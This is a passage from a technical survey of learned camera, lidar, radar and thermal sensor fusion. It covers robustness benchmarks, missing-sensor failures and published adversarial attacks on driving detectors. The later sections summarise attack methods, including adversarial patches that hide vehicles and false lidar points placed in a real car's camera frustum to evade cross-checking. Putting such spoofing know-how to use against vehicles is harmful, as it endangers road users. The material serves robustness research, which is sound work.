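The test used about 3,800 frames from KITTI, an older public driving dataset. The scores below are average precision (mAP for one object class) for 3D boxes at KITTI's moderate difficulty. The last column gives the score with noise on the camera or on the lidar, whichever is lower.

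| Fusion layer | Training data | Clean test | Worse of the two noisy tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging | Clean only | 0.727 | 0.418 |
| Averaging | Noise on both sensors at once | 0.667 | 0.527 |
| Averaging | Noise on one sensor, worst case | 0.671 | 0.621 |
| New layer | Clean only | 0.677 | 0.540 |
| New layer | Noise on both sensors at once | 0.648 | 0.583 |
| New layer | Noise on one sensor, worst case | 0.650 | 0.604 |

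Training against the worst single sensor recovered most of the loss. It also cut the gap between the two noisy scores from 22 points to 3, so the detector depended less heavily on one sensor. However, with the new layer and easily visible cars, training with noise on both sensors gave a better worst-case score (0.742) than training against the worst single sensor (0.682).

The clean score at moderate difficulty fell by nearly 6 points, although Kim and Ghosh wrote that their method preserves performance on clean data. A reviewer pointed this out in the comments published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, and added that the experiments covered only one task and one model. Another reviewer observed that the theory does not prove that the training algorithms work. The paper is best read as an early demonstration that the division of trust can be changed, with some loss of performance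 on clean data. The detectors it tested are long out of date, and the test noise was of the same kind as the training noise.

### Modality competition

The linear model assumes that both sensors' features are equally good and that training only has to set their weights. A deep network also has to learn the features themselves, and one modality can prevent it from learning useful features from another.

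In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in video from pictures, sound and optical flow, which records how each part of the image moves. In all four combinations of these inputs, the network did worse than one with fewer inputs, even though it could in principle have done at least as well by setting the extra inputs' weights to zero.

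| Inputs | Best single input | Joint training | Gradient-Blending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures and sound | 72.6% | 71.4% | 74.7% |
| Pictures and flow | 72.6% | 71.3% | 73.1% |
| Sound and flow | 62.1% | 58.3% | 66.3% |
| All three | 72.6% | 70.0% | 74.9% |

The joint networks usually did better than single-input ones on the training videos but worse on new videos, which means they were overfitting (learning details that don't generalise). They overfitted to sound fastest and to pictures slowest, so no single training schedule suited both.

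Gradient-Blending, the remedy that Wang and colleagues proposed, gives each input its own classifier in addition to the joint one. It weights each classifier's loss by G/O², where G is how much its performance on held-out data has improved and O is how much its overfitting has grown. For pictures and sound, the sound classifier got a weight of only 0.014, yet the network improved most on actions with a distinctive sound, such as clapping and laughing. Joint training is not always harmful, since on a dataset of sound events it outperformed training on either input alone even without Gradient-Blending.

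Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, offered an explanation by proving what happens in a simple two-input network. For each class, let Γ measure how well an encoder has picked up its modality's relevant feature. Early in training, Γ grows at each step by roughly

η × A × Γ^(q−1), with q at least 3

where η is the learning rate and A is roughly constant. Because growth depends on a power of Γ, a small lead widens quickly. With q = 3 and equal A, suppose two encoders start at 0.011 and 0.010. By the time the first reaches 1, the second has reached only about 0.1. The first encoder can by then explain the training labels, so little error remains to drive the second one's learning, and it stays near its starting level.

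A fusion model is more likely to learn to rely on a modality with a stronger signal, but its random starting weights also matter. Huang and colleagues prove that the model still has some chance of relying on a much weaker modality. If this carries over to larger networks, two copies of the same model, trained on the same data from different starting weights, could depend on different sensors. Testing one copy would then reveal little about the other's weak point.

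They also classified products from images and text, and a text-only network beat the joint one. Each encoder from the joint network, tested alone, did worse than its counterpart trained alone. The joint network's image encoder had zero accuracy on some classes, including "fabric", that an image-only network could partly recognise. This matters for sensor failure because a fusion model like this has no working backup despite its second input, and giving the neglected input more weight after training wouldn't help.

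Neither experiment used vehicle sensors, and the proof covers a network far simpler than BEVFusion.

### Measuring and correcting the imbalance

*GeoBalance* (2026) warns that a fusion model can score well on the standard test while relying on a single modality, then fail when that modality is corrupted or contradicts the others. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) raises the same concern for control systems, where sensor faults and blocked views are routine.

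One way to measure the imbalance is to train a simple classifier on each encoder's features separately and compare the accuracies. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) counts a gap above 0.15 as high. It reports a gap of 0.268 on CREMA-D, a dataset for recognising emotions from faces and voices, where sound dominates. On another dataset, Twitter15, the gap was 0.150 with a standard deviation of 0.096 across five training runs, so whether it counts as high could change from one run to the next.

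A large gap also isn't necessarily a training failure. On two sentiment datasets in the same paper, text alone comes within about one percentage point of all the modalities together, so the other inputs may have little to add. *Before Fusion, Ask What to Keep* (2026) cites work arguing, for similar reasons, that perfectly balanced learning is not always best. But if a system may come under attack, a sensor that adds nothing to normal accuracy can still be worth training well, because it may be the only one still giving reliable data.

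*MOSAIC* (2026) sorts the remedies into three groups. Some shrink the dominant modality's updates so that it learns more slowly. Others adjust the features, for instance by resetting an undertrained encoder. The third group changes the data. Modality dropout, for example, randomly withholds inputs during training. Most of the evidence comes from audio-visual classification, so it is uncertain how well these methods transfer to radar, lidar and cameras.

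Even a well-trained encoder can be used badly by the fusion model. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) argues that balancing methods repair undertrained encoders but don't correct how much the finished model depends on each modality. As in the linear problem, two excellent encoders that supply the same information still allow any value of a.

### Is a gating weight an estimate of reliability?

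Gating and attention seem to solve this by choosing new weights for every input. An engineer would want a camera's gate to close in fog, for example, and some models do behave this way. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) reports that as researchers masked or covered more of one sensor's input, the model's attention moved steadily to the intact sensor. With about half of both inputs corrupted, the full model had an error of roughly 0.3 m, compared with near 1.3 m for the version without attention.

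But adding a gate doesn't guarantee this. Wang and colleagues tried two standard gates on their video task, and both models did worse than one using pictures alone. They also let the network learn the weights of its training losses. The weights shifted towards the joint classifier, which had the lowest training error, and the model did about as poorly as it did with ordinary joint training.

Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, explain why such a weight can't simply be read as reliability. Their medical model gives each input an estimate μ, a variance σ² and a separate "reliability weight" r between 0 and 1. Fusion is inverse-variance weighting with each input's weight multiplied by r, so that input counts in proportion to

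r / σ²

Training depends only on the ratio of the weight r to the variance. A weight of 0.4 with a variance of 1 gives the same prediction as a weight of 0.8 with a variance of 2, so the training data can't establish which is right. Palo and colleagues therefore describe r as an evidence weight, not as a probability that the input is good. When they corrupted the inputs, which included chest X-rays and heart traces, the weights responded differently across modalities and failed under severe corruption.

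Telling a fusion model exactly which sensors are corrupted may not help it. *Reliability-Gated Fusion of Consumer Head and Foot IMUs for Lower-Body 3D Pose* (2026) combines inertial sensors on the head and feet to estimate a person's leg positions. Gates that learned one weight per sensor did no better than fixed weights under any of the faults tested, though gates on individual feature channels did help. Replacing the learned gate with the true record of which sensors were corrupted sharply increased the error, a result the paper calls "catastrophic". The correct gate switched off both foot sensors for a whole recording, but training had masked them only in short bursts, so the rest of the network had never learned to work without them.

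A gate may also give too much weight to a forged signal. In recordings without forged signals, weak and noisy signals tend to have large errors, and strong, clean ones small errors. A gate can lower the training error by learning this association. A forged signal is often stronger than the real one and can be just as clean, so it may have the features that the gate has learned to weight heavily.

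Suppose a radar and a camera both report 100 m and a gate gives them equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.5. A spoofer then moves the radar reading to 150 m. With fixed weights, the estimate moves to 125 m. If the forged echo's strength also raises the radar's score by 2, the usual softmax formula gives the radar a weight of e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88, and the estimate moves to 144 m. The attacker gains from both the false reading and the extra weight. Palo and colleagues' model calculates a value r for each input from that input's own estimate and variance, so disagreement with the other inputs can't lower r. They prove that a low r limits an input's influence, but only for a fixed r, and they note that changing the input may also change r.

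The gating experiments described here used noise, masking and sensor faults, not forged signals, so the rise in weight is a prediction from the mechanism. A gate might instead reduce the weight of an unusually strong signal, especially if its training included forgeries.

Zhou and colleagues, who mainly studied attacks on camera-radar models, suggest a gate that also receives a measure of consistency between the two sensors. This gate would detect the 50 m disagreement, but it would still need other evidence to choose between the sensors, such as their estimated uncertainties. Those could favour a clean forged echo over a poor camera image.

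## How well does learned fusion work when a sensor is degraded or missing?

When a fusion model loses a sensor, it should do at least as well as the remaining sensors would alone. Otherwise, an engineer could get better results by switching to a single-sensor detector. Many camera-lidar detectors fail this test. In one comparison, six of ten detected almost nothing without lidar, although all the cameras still worked. The other four, designed with missing sensors in mind, kept more than half of their normal score.

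### How researchers build a corruption benchmark

A corruption benchmark starts with recorded driving data in which people have labelled the objects. Software then damages the sensor data and leaves the labels unchanged, so researchers can compare a detector's scores on the original and damaged data. Most camera-lidar benchmarks use nuScenes, the public dataset on which BEVFusion was scored earlier.

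*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines ten corruptions at three levels of severity. Seven are listed here, and the other three are darkness, excessive brightness and motion blur.

| Corruption | Sensors affected | Mildest level | Harshest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | Both | 300 m visibility | 50 m visibility |
| Snow | Both | 5 mm per hour | 70 mm per hour |
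| Missing points | Lidar | 70% removed | 90% removed |
| Fewer laser beams | Lidar | 16 of 32 left | 4 of 32 left |
| Missing images | Cameras | 20% chance | 60% chance |
| Sensors misaligned | Both | 1°, in 20% of the data | 3°, in 60% of the data |
| Frozen frames | Both | 20% chance | 60% chance |

For snow, the software models the flakes as opaque spheres and calculates how wet ground reflects the laser. For fog, it weakens the lidar returns and degrades the images to match the same visibility.

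Beemelmanns and colleagues measured how much of its normal nuScenes detection score (NDS) each of five detectors kept. NDS combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation and speed. CMT kept the most, 86.5% on average, and DeepInteraction kept the least, 79.5%. They attribute CMT's result partly to training with randomly missing sensors, and DeepInteraction's to mixing camera and lidar features early.

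These averages make the detectors look safer than they are, partly because none of the ten corruptions removes the lidar completely. NDS also falls more slowly than mAP, because it includes the accuracy of the boxes around objects a model still finds. In a later test with a narrowed lidar view, BEVFusion kept 64% of its NDS but only 32% of its mAP.

*MSC-Bench*, a successor benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), has 16 corruption types, six of which combine a camera fault with a different lidar fault. IS-Fusion, the best detector on clean data, kept 62% of its NDS on the corrupted data, averaging about 0.46. CMT scored slightly lower on clean data but kept 67%, averaging about 0.49.

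The severity of the degradation also matters. Detectors in the same benchmark handled fog at 300 m and 150 m visibility but performed much worse at 50 m, so a test that stopped at 150 m would have missed the decline.

### What happens when a whole sensor disappears?

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared ten fusion detectors after removing all lidar points, keeping only the lidar points from the front 120°, or blanking all the camera images. The table gives mAP for five of the ten, including the team's own model, MoME, and for two single-sensor detectors.

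| Detector | Clean data | No lidar | No cameras | Lidar in front only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 0.349 | 0.349 | – | 0.349 |
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 0.562 | – | 0.562 | 0.157 |
| BEVFusion | 0.685 | 0.002 | 0.588 | 0.220 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.699 | 0.000 | 0.539 | 0.212 |
| SparseFusion | 0.710 | 0.000 | 0.597 | 0.240 |
| CMT | 0.703 | 0.383 | 0.617 | 0.439 |
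| MoME | 0.712 | 0.425 | 0.636 | 0.506 |

Losing lidar hurt the fusion detectors far more than losing cameras. Nine of the ten at least matched CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector, when they had no camera input, but six scored 0.002 or less without lidar, far below a camera-only detector that is itself not very good.

The camera features may still be useful even when the score is zero. BEVFusion's final layers learned from camera and lidar maps together, so an empty lidar map gives them a kind of input that was absent from their training. TransFusion, another of the six, depends on lidar more directly because it uses lidar points to choose where to look for objects. Without them, it has no good candidates to check against the images.

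Processing camera and lidar data separately is not enough to prevent this. SparseFusion also scored zero without lidar, although Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute its robustness to its parallel branches for the two sensors.

Partial loss can be almost as damaging. When lidar covered only the front third of the 360-degree view, the same six detectors did worse than DETR3D, which uses no lidar. BEVFusion scored 0.220, close to a third of its normal score and roughly what it would get if it detected objects normally in front and none elsewhere. Cameras still covered the other two-thirds, but the model could hardly use them.

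### Which single-sensor detector is a fair comparison?

Whether a fusion model passes the test depends on which single-sensor detector it is compared with. MoME's 0.425 without lidar beats DETR3D, but the camera-only BEVFormer scored 0.445 in the BEVFusion paper's comparison. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because that comparison used different test data and BEVFormer also uses earlier frames, but they do show that DETR3D is easy to beat. CenterPoint is also fairly easy to beat, since a lidar-only version of TransFusion scored 0.640 against CenterPoint's 0.592 on data recorded in rain.

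The best comparison is between a fusion model that has lost a sensor and the single-sensor detector it was built from. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) first trained a camera-only detector, which scored 0.326. They then built it into a modified BEVFusion, called Grace-BEV, and trained the whole model with sensors randomly missing. Without lidar, Grace-BEV scored 0.328, while the unmodified model scored zero. Grace-BEV therefore does no worse than the camera-only detector, but fusion adds almost nothing once the lidar is gone. It scored 0.683 on clean data, so losing the lidar still cuts its score by more than half.

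Small differences should not decide whether a model passes the test, because two papers disagree on DeepInteraction. When the cameras fail, Park and colleagues report that it scores below CenterPoint, 0.539 against 0.562, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.599 against 0.563, which is a pass. Both papers show the collapse without lidar, and it is too large for such differences to explain.

*MambaFusion* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a model trained with sensors randomly missing. The model kept 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar.

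### Can a model tell that its input is bad?

MoME has a camera decoder, a lidar decoder and a combined decoder, and a small network called a router chooses between them for each candidate object. When the lidar was missing, the router sent 92% of candidates to the camera decoder. In simulated fog, it sent 99% to the combined decoder, slightly more than the 94% on clean data. That may be reasonable, because both sensors still supplied some information, but it means the router's choices would not alert anyone to the fog.

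Grace-BEV uses a router to mix two versions of the camera features, one of which uses lidar to estimate depth. The average weight on the lidar-guided version was 0.81 on clean data and fell only to about 0.49 when there was no lidar. Zhang and colleagues state that this weight is not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability.

### Damage to both sensors at once

Bad weather rarely affects only one sensor. In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) applied heavy simulated corruption to the lidar, the cameras or both. Their results let us calculate how many points (hundredths of mAP) BEVFusion lost from its clean score of 0.685.

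| Corruption | Lidar damaged | Cameras damaged | Sum of the two | Both damaged together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | 5.2 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Snow | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 12.1 |
| Motion blur | 10.9 | 4.3 | 15.2 | 17.7 |

In all three cases, degrading both sensors together reduced performance by more than the sum of the two separate losses. This makes sense because a model can use the cameras to make up for poor lidar data only while the cameras still work. Testing one sensor at a time therefore underestimates the effect of weather.

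Fusion can still help when both inputs are poor. In the harshest simulated fog used by Zhang and colleagues, DETR3D scored 0.171 with cameras, CenterPoint 0.347 with lidar and BEVFusion 0.500 with both. But in the second-harshest snow, where the camera-only detector scored zero, the seven unmodified fusion models scored between 0.064 and 0.076, worse than CenterPoint's 0.119 with lidar alone.

### What simulated weather leaves out

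Benchmarks can use "snow" to mean very different conditions. In three tests on nuScenes, BEVFusion scored 0.628 in Park and colleagues' snow, 0.564 in Ding and colleagues' heavy snow, and 0.005 in Zhang and colleagues' harshest snow. Zhang and colleagues' simulation removes lidar points at random, shifts the remaining ones and adds false ones, so it may be harsher than any snow in which people would drive. An average over many corruptions also depends on which ones its designers included. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports such an average, with its detector losing only 6.7 points across a benchmark's simulated corruptions.

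BEVFusion scored 0.699 on the rainy scenes recorded in nuScenes, slightly above its result for the whole validation set, but only 0.374 in the harshest simulated rain. The recorded rain was probably much lighter, so the higher score is weak evidence of how BEVFusion would perform in a downpour.

At night, by contrast, BEVFusion scored lower on recorded scenes (0.428) than in the harshest simulation (0.621). Darkness doesn't affect lidar, yet the lidar-only CenterPoint also fell, from 0.562 overall to 0.354 on the night scenes, so much of the drop must come from something else, such as which objects were on the road and how far away they were. A fair test on recorded data has to compare detectors on the same scenes. On the night scenes, most fusion models beat the lidar-only version of TransFusion, which scored 0.375, but UniTR scored 0.366.

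Simulations also leave out how faults develop and interact. Zhang and colleagues point out that real rain or snow, changing light, dirt on the sensors and the sensors' own processing affect one another over time. For example, spray from a lorry can cover a camera lens for several seconds while the lidar registers the spray as a surface. Damaging each recorded frame separately does not reproduce that sequence.

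### Adding radar

Radar should help most in bad weather. *RAF* (2026) tests this on K-Radar, a dataset that includes driving in bad weather, with a detector that combines camera, lidar and radar. The detector estimates the reliability of each part of the camera image and suppresses the parts that weather has spoiled. Overall, it did better than detectors using only lidar and radar, which is the right comparison for judging whether a weather-damaged camera is still worth including. However, an overall gain could hide losses in particular conditions. The method does not yet estimate the reliability of the lidar or the radar.

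Models that combine only cameras and radar seem to depend more on the camera. Zhou and colleagues found that deliberate changes to the camera image did much more damage than changes to the radar points. The dominant sensor therefore depends on which sensors are combined, so a result for lidar and cameras may not hold for radar and cameras.

Position errors can also ruin a fused estimate, even when no data is missing. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) combines a camera with lists of objects received by radio from outside the car. When the researchers added large position and rotation errors to these lists, a model trained on accurate lists fell to an NDS of 0.02. Models trained with such errors stayed close to or above the camera-only result in most settings. A radar-camera model trained with mild errors still had an NDS of 0.49 at the highest error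 level.

### Visible and thermal cameras

When a visible-light camera is paired with a thermal camera, the visible image degrades every night. The visible image is usually better by day, and the thermal image is usually better at night or in thin smoke. A fused detector therefore has to beat whichever camera is better in the current conditions, and an average score over day and night can hide a failure in either.

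Fusion can do worse than the better camera if it treats a dark image as evidence that nobody is there. Suppose a visible-light detector finds 95% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The thermal detector reports an 80% probability of a pedestrian, or odds of 4 to 1, and the visible-light detector reports nothing. If the two detectors' errors are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by

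P(no detection | pedestrian) / P(no detection | no pedestrian)

By day this ratio is 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.05, and the probability falls to 17%. At night it is 0.80 / 0.99, or about 0.81, and the probability falls only to 76%. A system that uses the daytime ratio at night would reject a pedestrian whom the thermal camera alone would report. If the visible image is blank, the ratio should be 1 and the probability should stay at 80%.

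A second problem is misregistration, which means that the same object appears in different places in the two images. Two cameras mounted side by side, a distance B apart, can be aligned exactly for only one distance Z₀. For an object of width W at distance Z, the remaining offset is

offset, in object widths = (B / W) × |1 − Z / Z₀|

With thermal and visible cameras 10 cm apart and aligned for 50 m, a person half a metre wide at 10 m is offset by 16% of their width, which a network can probably tolerate. A drone 30 cm wide at 200 m is offset by its entire width, so its thermal and visible features no longer overlap. If the two frames are taken a thirtieth of a second apart, a drone crossing the view at 20 m/s also moves 67 cm between them, more than twice its width. A fused detector may then treat one drone as two weak detections and miss it, even though either camera's image alone was good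 enough to detect it.

### Drone detection and silent drones

When radar or a radio receiver detects a possible drone, a camera helps distinguish it from a bird. A thermal camera can help at night if the drone's motors or battery are warm enough. Any of these sensors can stop contributing while the others still work.

In the outdoor drone test by Dickerson and colleagues, the passive receivers filled the gaps in the radar's coverage. If the drone had transmitted nothing, the fused track would have lost the 22.7% of the flight that the radar missed. Even with the transmitter on, the radar and receivers overlapped for only about 35% of the flight, so their readings could not be cross-checked for the rest.

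A fusion model can also misclassify a drone because the drone isn't transmitting. Suppose radar and cameras together give an 80% probability that an object is a drone and not a bird. If 90% of the drones in the training data transmitted, the absence of a signal cuts the odds to a tenth of their previous value, and the probability falls to 29%. If only half transmitted, it falls to 67%. A model trained mainly on transmitting drones may therefore label silent ones as birds.

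### False tracks and SpoofTrackBench

A tracker has to decide which new detection belongs to which existing track, a step called data association. Global nearest neighbour (GNN) pairs detections with tracks to minimize the total distance between them. Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) instead averages all the detections inside a track's gate, weighting each by the probability that it belongs to the track.

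When there is a false detection, GNN chooses a single detection and is either right or completely wrong, while JPDA averages the detections and is usually slightly wrong. Suppose a tracker predicts a drone at 100 m, with a standard deviation of 5 m for new detections. If the real detection is at 102 m and a false one is at 94 m, GNN chooses the real one, while JPDA's average of 99.2 m is 2.8 m off. If the real one is at 104 m and the false one is at 97 m, GNN chooses the false one and is 7 m off, while JPDA's average of 100.3 m is 3.7 m off.

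Le and Le (2025), in *SpoofTrackBench*, compared the two on a simulated radar scene with three moving objects and one stationary one. They created the spoofed detections with formulas and did not transmit false signals to a radar:

- Drift adds an offset to the true position that grows steadily with time, in a fixed direction.
- Ghost adds detections where there is no object.
- Mirror reflects the true position across a line, so a detection at (x, y) moves to (2x₀ − x, y).

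| Type of spoofing | Mean error, GNN | Mean error, JPDA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | 77.1 m | 66.1 m |
| Ghost | 66.3 m | 77.1 m |
| Mirror | 72.1 m | 75.4 m |

GNN did better against ghosts and JPDA against drift, as Le and Le expected from how the trackers work. They list no comparable errors without spoofing, so it is unclear how much of the roughly 70 m error the spoofing caused. They also don't show how much the results varied between runs. They report an overall average of 76.24 m, but the mean of the six results is 72.3 m. The paper also uses "GNN" for a graph neural network, so it is uncertain which tracker produced the first column.

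The benchmark's design includes aircraft position broadcasts and detectors for mobile-network signals, but the published errors are for radar tracking alone, so they don't show whether a second sensor would have removed the false tracks. A camera with a clear view could expose a false track by showing empty sky. A radio receiver couldn't distinguish a false echo from a drone that isn't transmitting, because it would detect no signal in either case.

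## Can an attacker defeat a learned fusion model through one sensor?

In most published tests, an attack through one sensor, called a single-source attack, defeated the learned fusion model. In one experiment on recorded driving data, researchers digitally added a pattern to the back of a vehicle in the camera images. This hid the vehicle from six camera-lidar models, although the lidar data was unchanged.

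Designers often hope that an untouched sensor will correct a deceived one. A fusion model under attack usually does better than the attacked sensor would alone. A stricter test, which the previous section applied to missing sensors, is whether the model does at least as well as the untouched sensor would alone. Fusion models often fail this test under attack too.

### Fusion models compared with single-sensor models

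The best evidence for the hope comes from *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The researchers built four versions of YOLOv4, a detector that draws flat boxes around objects in a picture. One used only camera images and another used only lidar. The early-fusion version added lidar depth to the picture as extra channels alongside red, green and blue. The version they called late fusion processed the two inputs in separate networks and joined the features just before the final layers.

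On 202 unaltered images from Waymo's public driving dataset, early fusion had an mAP of 0.361, late fusion 0.350, the camera alone 0.322 and lidar alone 0.238.

The team then searched for the alteration δ to one input that maximises

L(f(x₁ + δ, x₂), y), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

where f is the network, x₁ the attacked input, x₂ the untouched one, y the correct answer and L the error. The search repeatedly changes the input by a small amount in whichever direction raises the error. For the camera, δ changes pixel values, and for lidar it moves points in space. Wang and colleagues attacked either the whole input or only the parts inside the boxes around cars, which is closer to what someone could do with a sticker.

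Both fusion models were generally more accurate than the single-sensor models under attack. The advantage was largest for early fusion over the camera-only model when the attack covered the whole image, and for both fusion models over the lidar-only model when the attack targeted the lidar.

This result passes the easier test. To pass the stricter test during a camera attack, a fusion model would have to stay above 0.238, the lidar-only model's score. All the models did very badly under the strongest whole-image attacks, so they probably failed the stricter test.

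Some of the resistance to lidar attacks also came from the software turning the lidar points into a dense depth image, which smooths out small shifts. AVOD, the older camera-lidar detector that Kim and Ghosh modified, uses a top-down map that preserves those shifts, and it was very vulnerable, especially to lidar attacks. On the KITTI dataset, lidar attacks barely affected the early-fusion model, and Wang and colleagues suspected that it was making little use of lidar. Such a model is safe from false lidar data, but it also has little lidar information to help it correct a false camera image.

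### Adversarial training on one sensor

Adversarial training is the usual defence, but Wang and colleagues found that applying it to one sensor often made fusion models less robust, even to attacks on that same sensor.

Training on whole-image attacks made the early-fusion model less robust to camera attacks of all but extreme strength and lowered its clean mAP from 0.361 to 0.200. The same training made the late-fusion model more robust to whole-image attacks but not to attacks confined to cars. It seems to have made the models' predictions too conservative. In one example, the late-fusion model drew a very large box that contained the car but no longer marked the car's edges.

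Training on camera attacks also made both models much more vulnerable to lidar attacks. This may be because, as in the two-sensor linear model described earlier, taking weight away from one sensor gives more to the other. That does not explain the loss of robustness to attacks on the sensor used in training.

However, training on lidar attacks made the early-fusion model more robust to whole-lidar attacks, and AVOD became slightly more robust to attacks on whichever sensor the team had attacked in training. Training on attacks confined to cars did less harm than training on whole-input attacks.

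Training on attacks against both sensors at once worked better, though the gains were small and some models still did worse than before this training. These procedures all differ from Kim and Ghosh's, which trains against the worst single sensor.

### A patch that only the camera registers

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, attacked six camera-lidar models through the camera alone. They chose the camera because a printed patch is much cheaper than equipment for falsifying lidar data, even though these models normally depend more on lidar. They assumed the attacker knew the model completely.

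The team added the patches digitally to recorded nuScenes images. In the first experiment, the patch was on the back of a vehicle driving ahead of the car. In the second, it lay on the road in front of a car waiting at a traffic light. The table gives the model's average confidence that the target vehicle was there, and the mAP for all objects in the road scene.

| Model | Target vehicle, no patch | Patch on the vehicle | Road scene, no patch | Patch on the road |
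| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

BEVFusion-MIT is the model whose steps an earlier section described, and BEVFusion-PKU is a different model with the same name.

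The patch on the vehicle worked against all six fusion models. Their average confidence fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 threshold Cheng and colleagues use to count an object as detected. Detection of other objects hardly changed. Fusion still helped a little, since confidence fell by an average of 79% in the fusion models, compared with 90% in the camera-only model.

Fusion failed the stricter test, however, because a lidar-only detector has no camera input to alter, so the patch would not have affected it. For DeepInteraction, the harm from adding a camera outweighs the benefit under this attack. The camera raises the model's normal mAP on nuScenes from 0.692 with lidar alone to 0.699, but it also let the attacker cut the target's score by 83%.

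### How a disturbed feature spreads

Cheng and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified fusion layer. Suppose the camera features are a₁ and a₂, the lidar features are b₁, b₂ and b₃, and each fused feature is a weighted sum:

cᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + wᵢ₃b₁ + wᵢ₄b₂ + wᵢ₅b₃

If the patch changes a₁ by Δ, every fused feature cᵢ changes by wᵢ₁Δ. The lidar features are still correct, but later layers receive only the mixtures, so one false camera feature can alter all their inputs. The damage depends on the weights, and the attack would have no effect if the layer didn't use a₁ at all.

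A false camera input can also do more harm than a missing one. Suppose a detector adds up the evidence for a vehicle into a score s and converts it to a confidence of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Normally the lidar contributes 2 to s and the camera contributes 1.

| Camera input | Camera's contribution | Total evidence | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Missing | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
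| Attacked | −4 | −2 | 0.12 |

BEVFusion kept most of its score when researchers blanked its cameras, but it failed to detect the target vehicle when an adversarial patch covered part of the vehicle's back. This may be because a blanked camera only removes evidence that the vehicle is there, while an attacked camera can add evidence that it isn't. A model that passes a missing-sensor test may therefore still fail under attack.

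### Why some models withstood the road patch

The patch on the road reduced mAP by 57% for BEVFusion-PKU and 38% for BEVFusion-MIT, but changed it by less than 2% for the other four models. Pedestrians were among the worst-affected classes, with average precision falling from 0.990 to 0.242 for BEVFusion-PKU and from 0.989 to 0.337 for BEVFusion-MIT.

Cheng and colleagues looked for the parts of an image that matter by letting an attack change any pixel but penalising it for each change. The changes that remained after optimisation marked the sensitive areas. These were mostly on vehicles and pedestrians in DeepInteraction and the three models like it, but covered the whole scene, including the road, in the two BEVFusion models.

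The likely cause is the network that encodes the image. Both BEVFusion models used a Swin Transformer, whose attention layers combine information from distant parts of the picture, so a pattern on the road can change the features computed for a pedestrian several metres away. DeepInteraction, TransFusion and UVTR used ResNet, a convolutional network that mainly combines neighbouring pixels. When the team retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet, its sensitive areas became more concentrated on objects. This is good evidence for the explanation because only one component changed, but the comparison covered only the sensitivity map and didn't include a repeat of the full attack.

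Using ResNet would therefore protect against patches on the background but not against patches on the target itself.

### How far the patch results apply

Each of the two main experiments used a single nuScenes driving clip. The team optimised the patch on the first half and tested it on the second, so the target vehicle or the road layout was the same in both. The large falls show that these models can fail badly, but not how often a patch would work in an unfamiliar place.

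The team also tested a printed patch outdoors. They photographed three people near it, substituted the photographs for the front-camera images in 30 nuScenes frames with similar geometry, and kept the original lidar data. The average confidence for the three people fell from 0.672 to 0.217, so the pattern still works after being printed and photographed. Its effect on a moving car remains untested, because the experiment used no car and no lidar scan of the scene.

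The attack weakened with distance. In one test on BEVFusion-PKU, a road patch cut mAP by 59% at 9 m, by 9% at 9.5 m and by almost nothing at 10 m. Patches on a vehicle worked from farther away if they were large enough. At 15 m, the largest one tested cut DeepInteraction's confidence by 78%, and the smallest cut it by 4%.

### False lidar points that match the picture

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied the opposite case, in which the attacker adds false lidar points and leaves the camera alone. The attacker knows nothing about the model's internals.

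Simple spoofing, which adds a car-shaped cluster of lidar points without regard to what the camera shows, generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion models in this test. This is the clearest case of an untouched sensor correcting a spoofed one, because the camera image contained no car where the lidar data showed one. The fourth model, EPNet, was vulnerable, probably because it generally detected objects on weak evidence. Nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

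The attacker can avoid this conflict because a single camera records direction but not distance. An object at sideways position x and distance z appears at image position

u = f × x / z

where f is the focal length. An object 1 m to the side at 25 m therefore appears in the same place as one 1.28 m to the side at 32 m. All the points that fall inside one object's outline in the picture form a pyramid with its tip at the camera, called a frustum. If the attacker puts false lidar points in the frustum of a real car, the camera's view of that car appears to support them.

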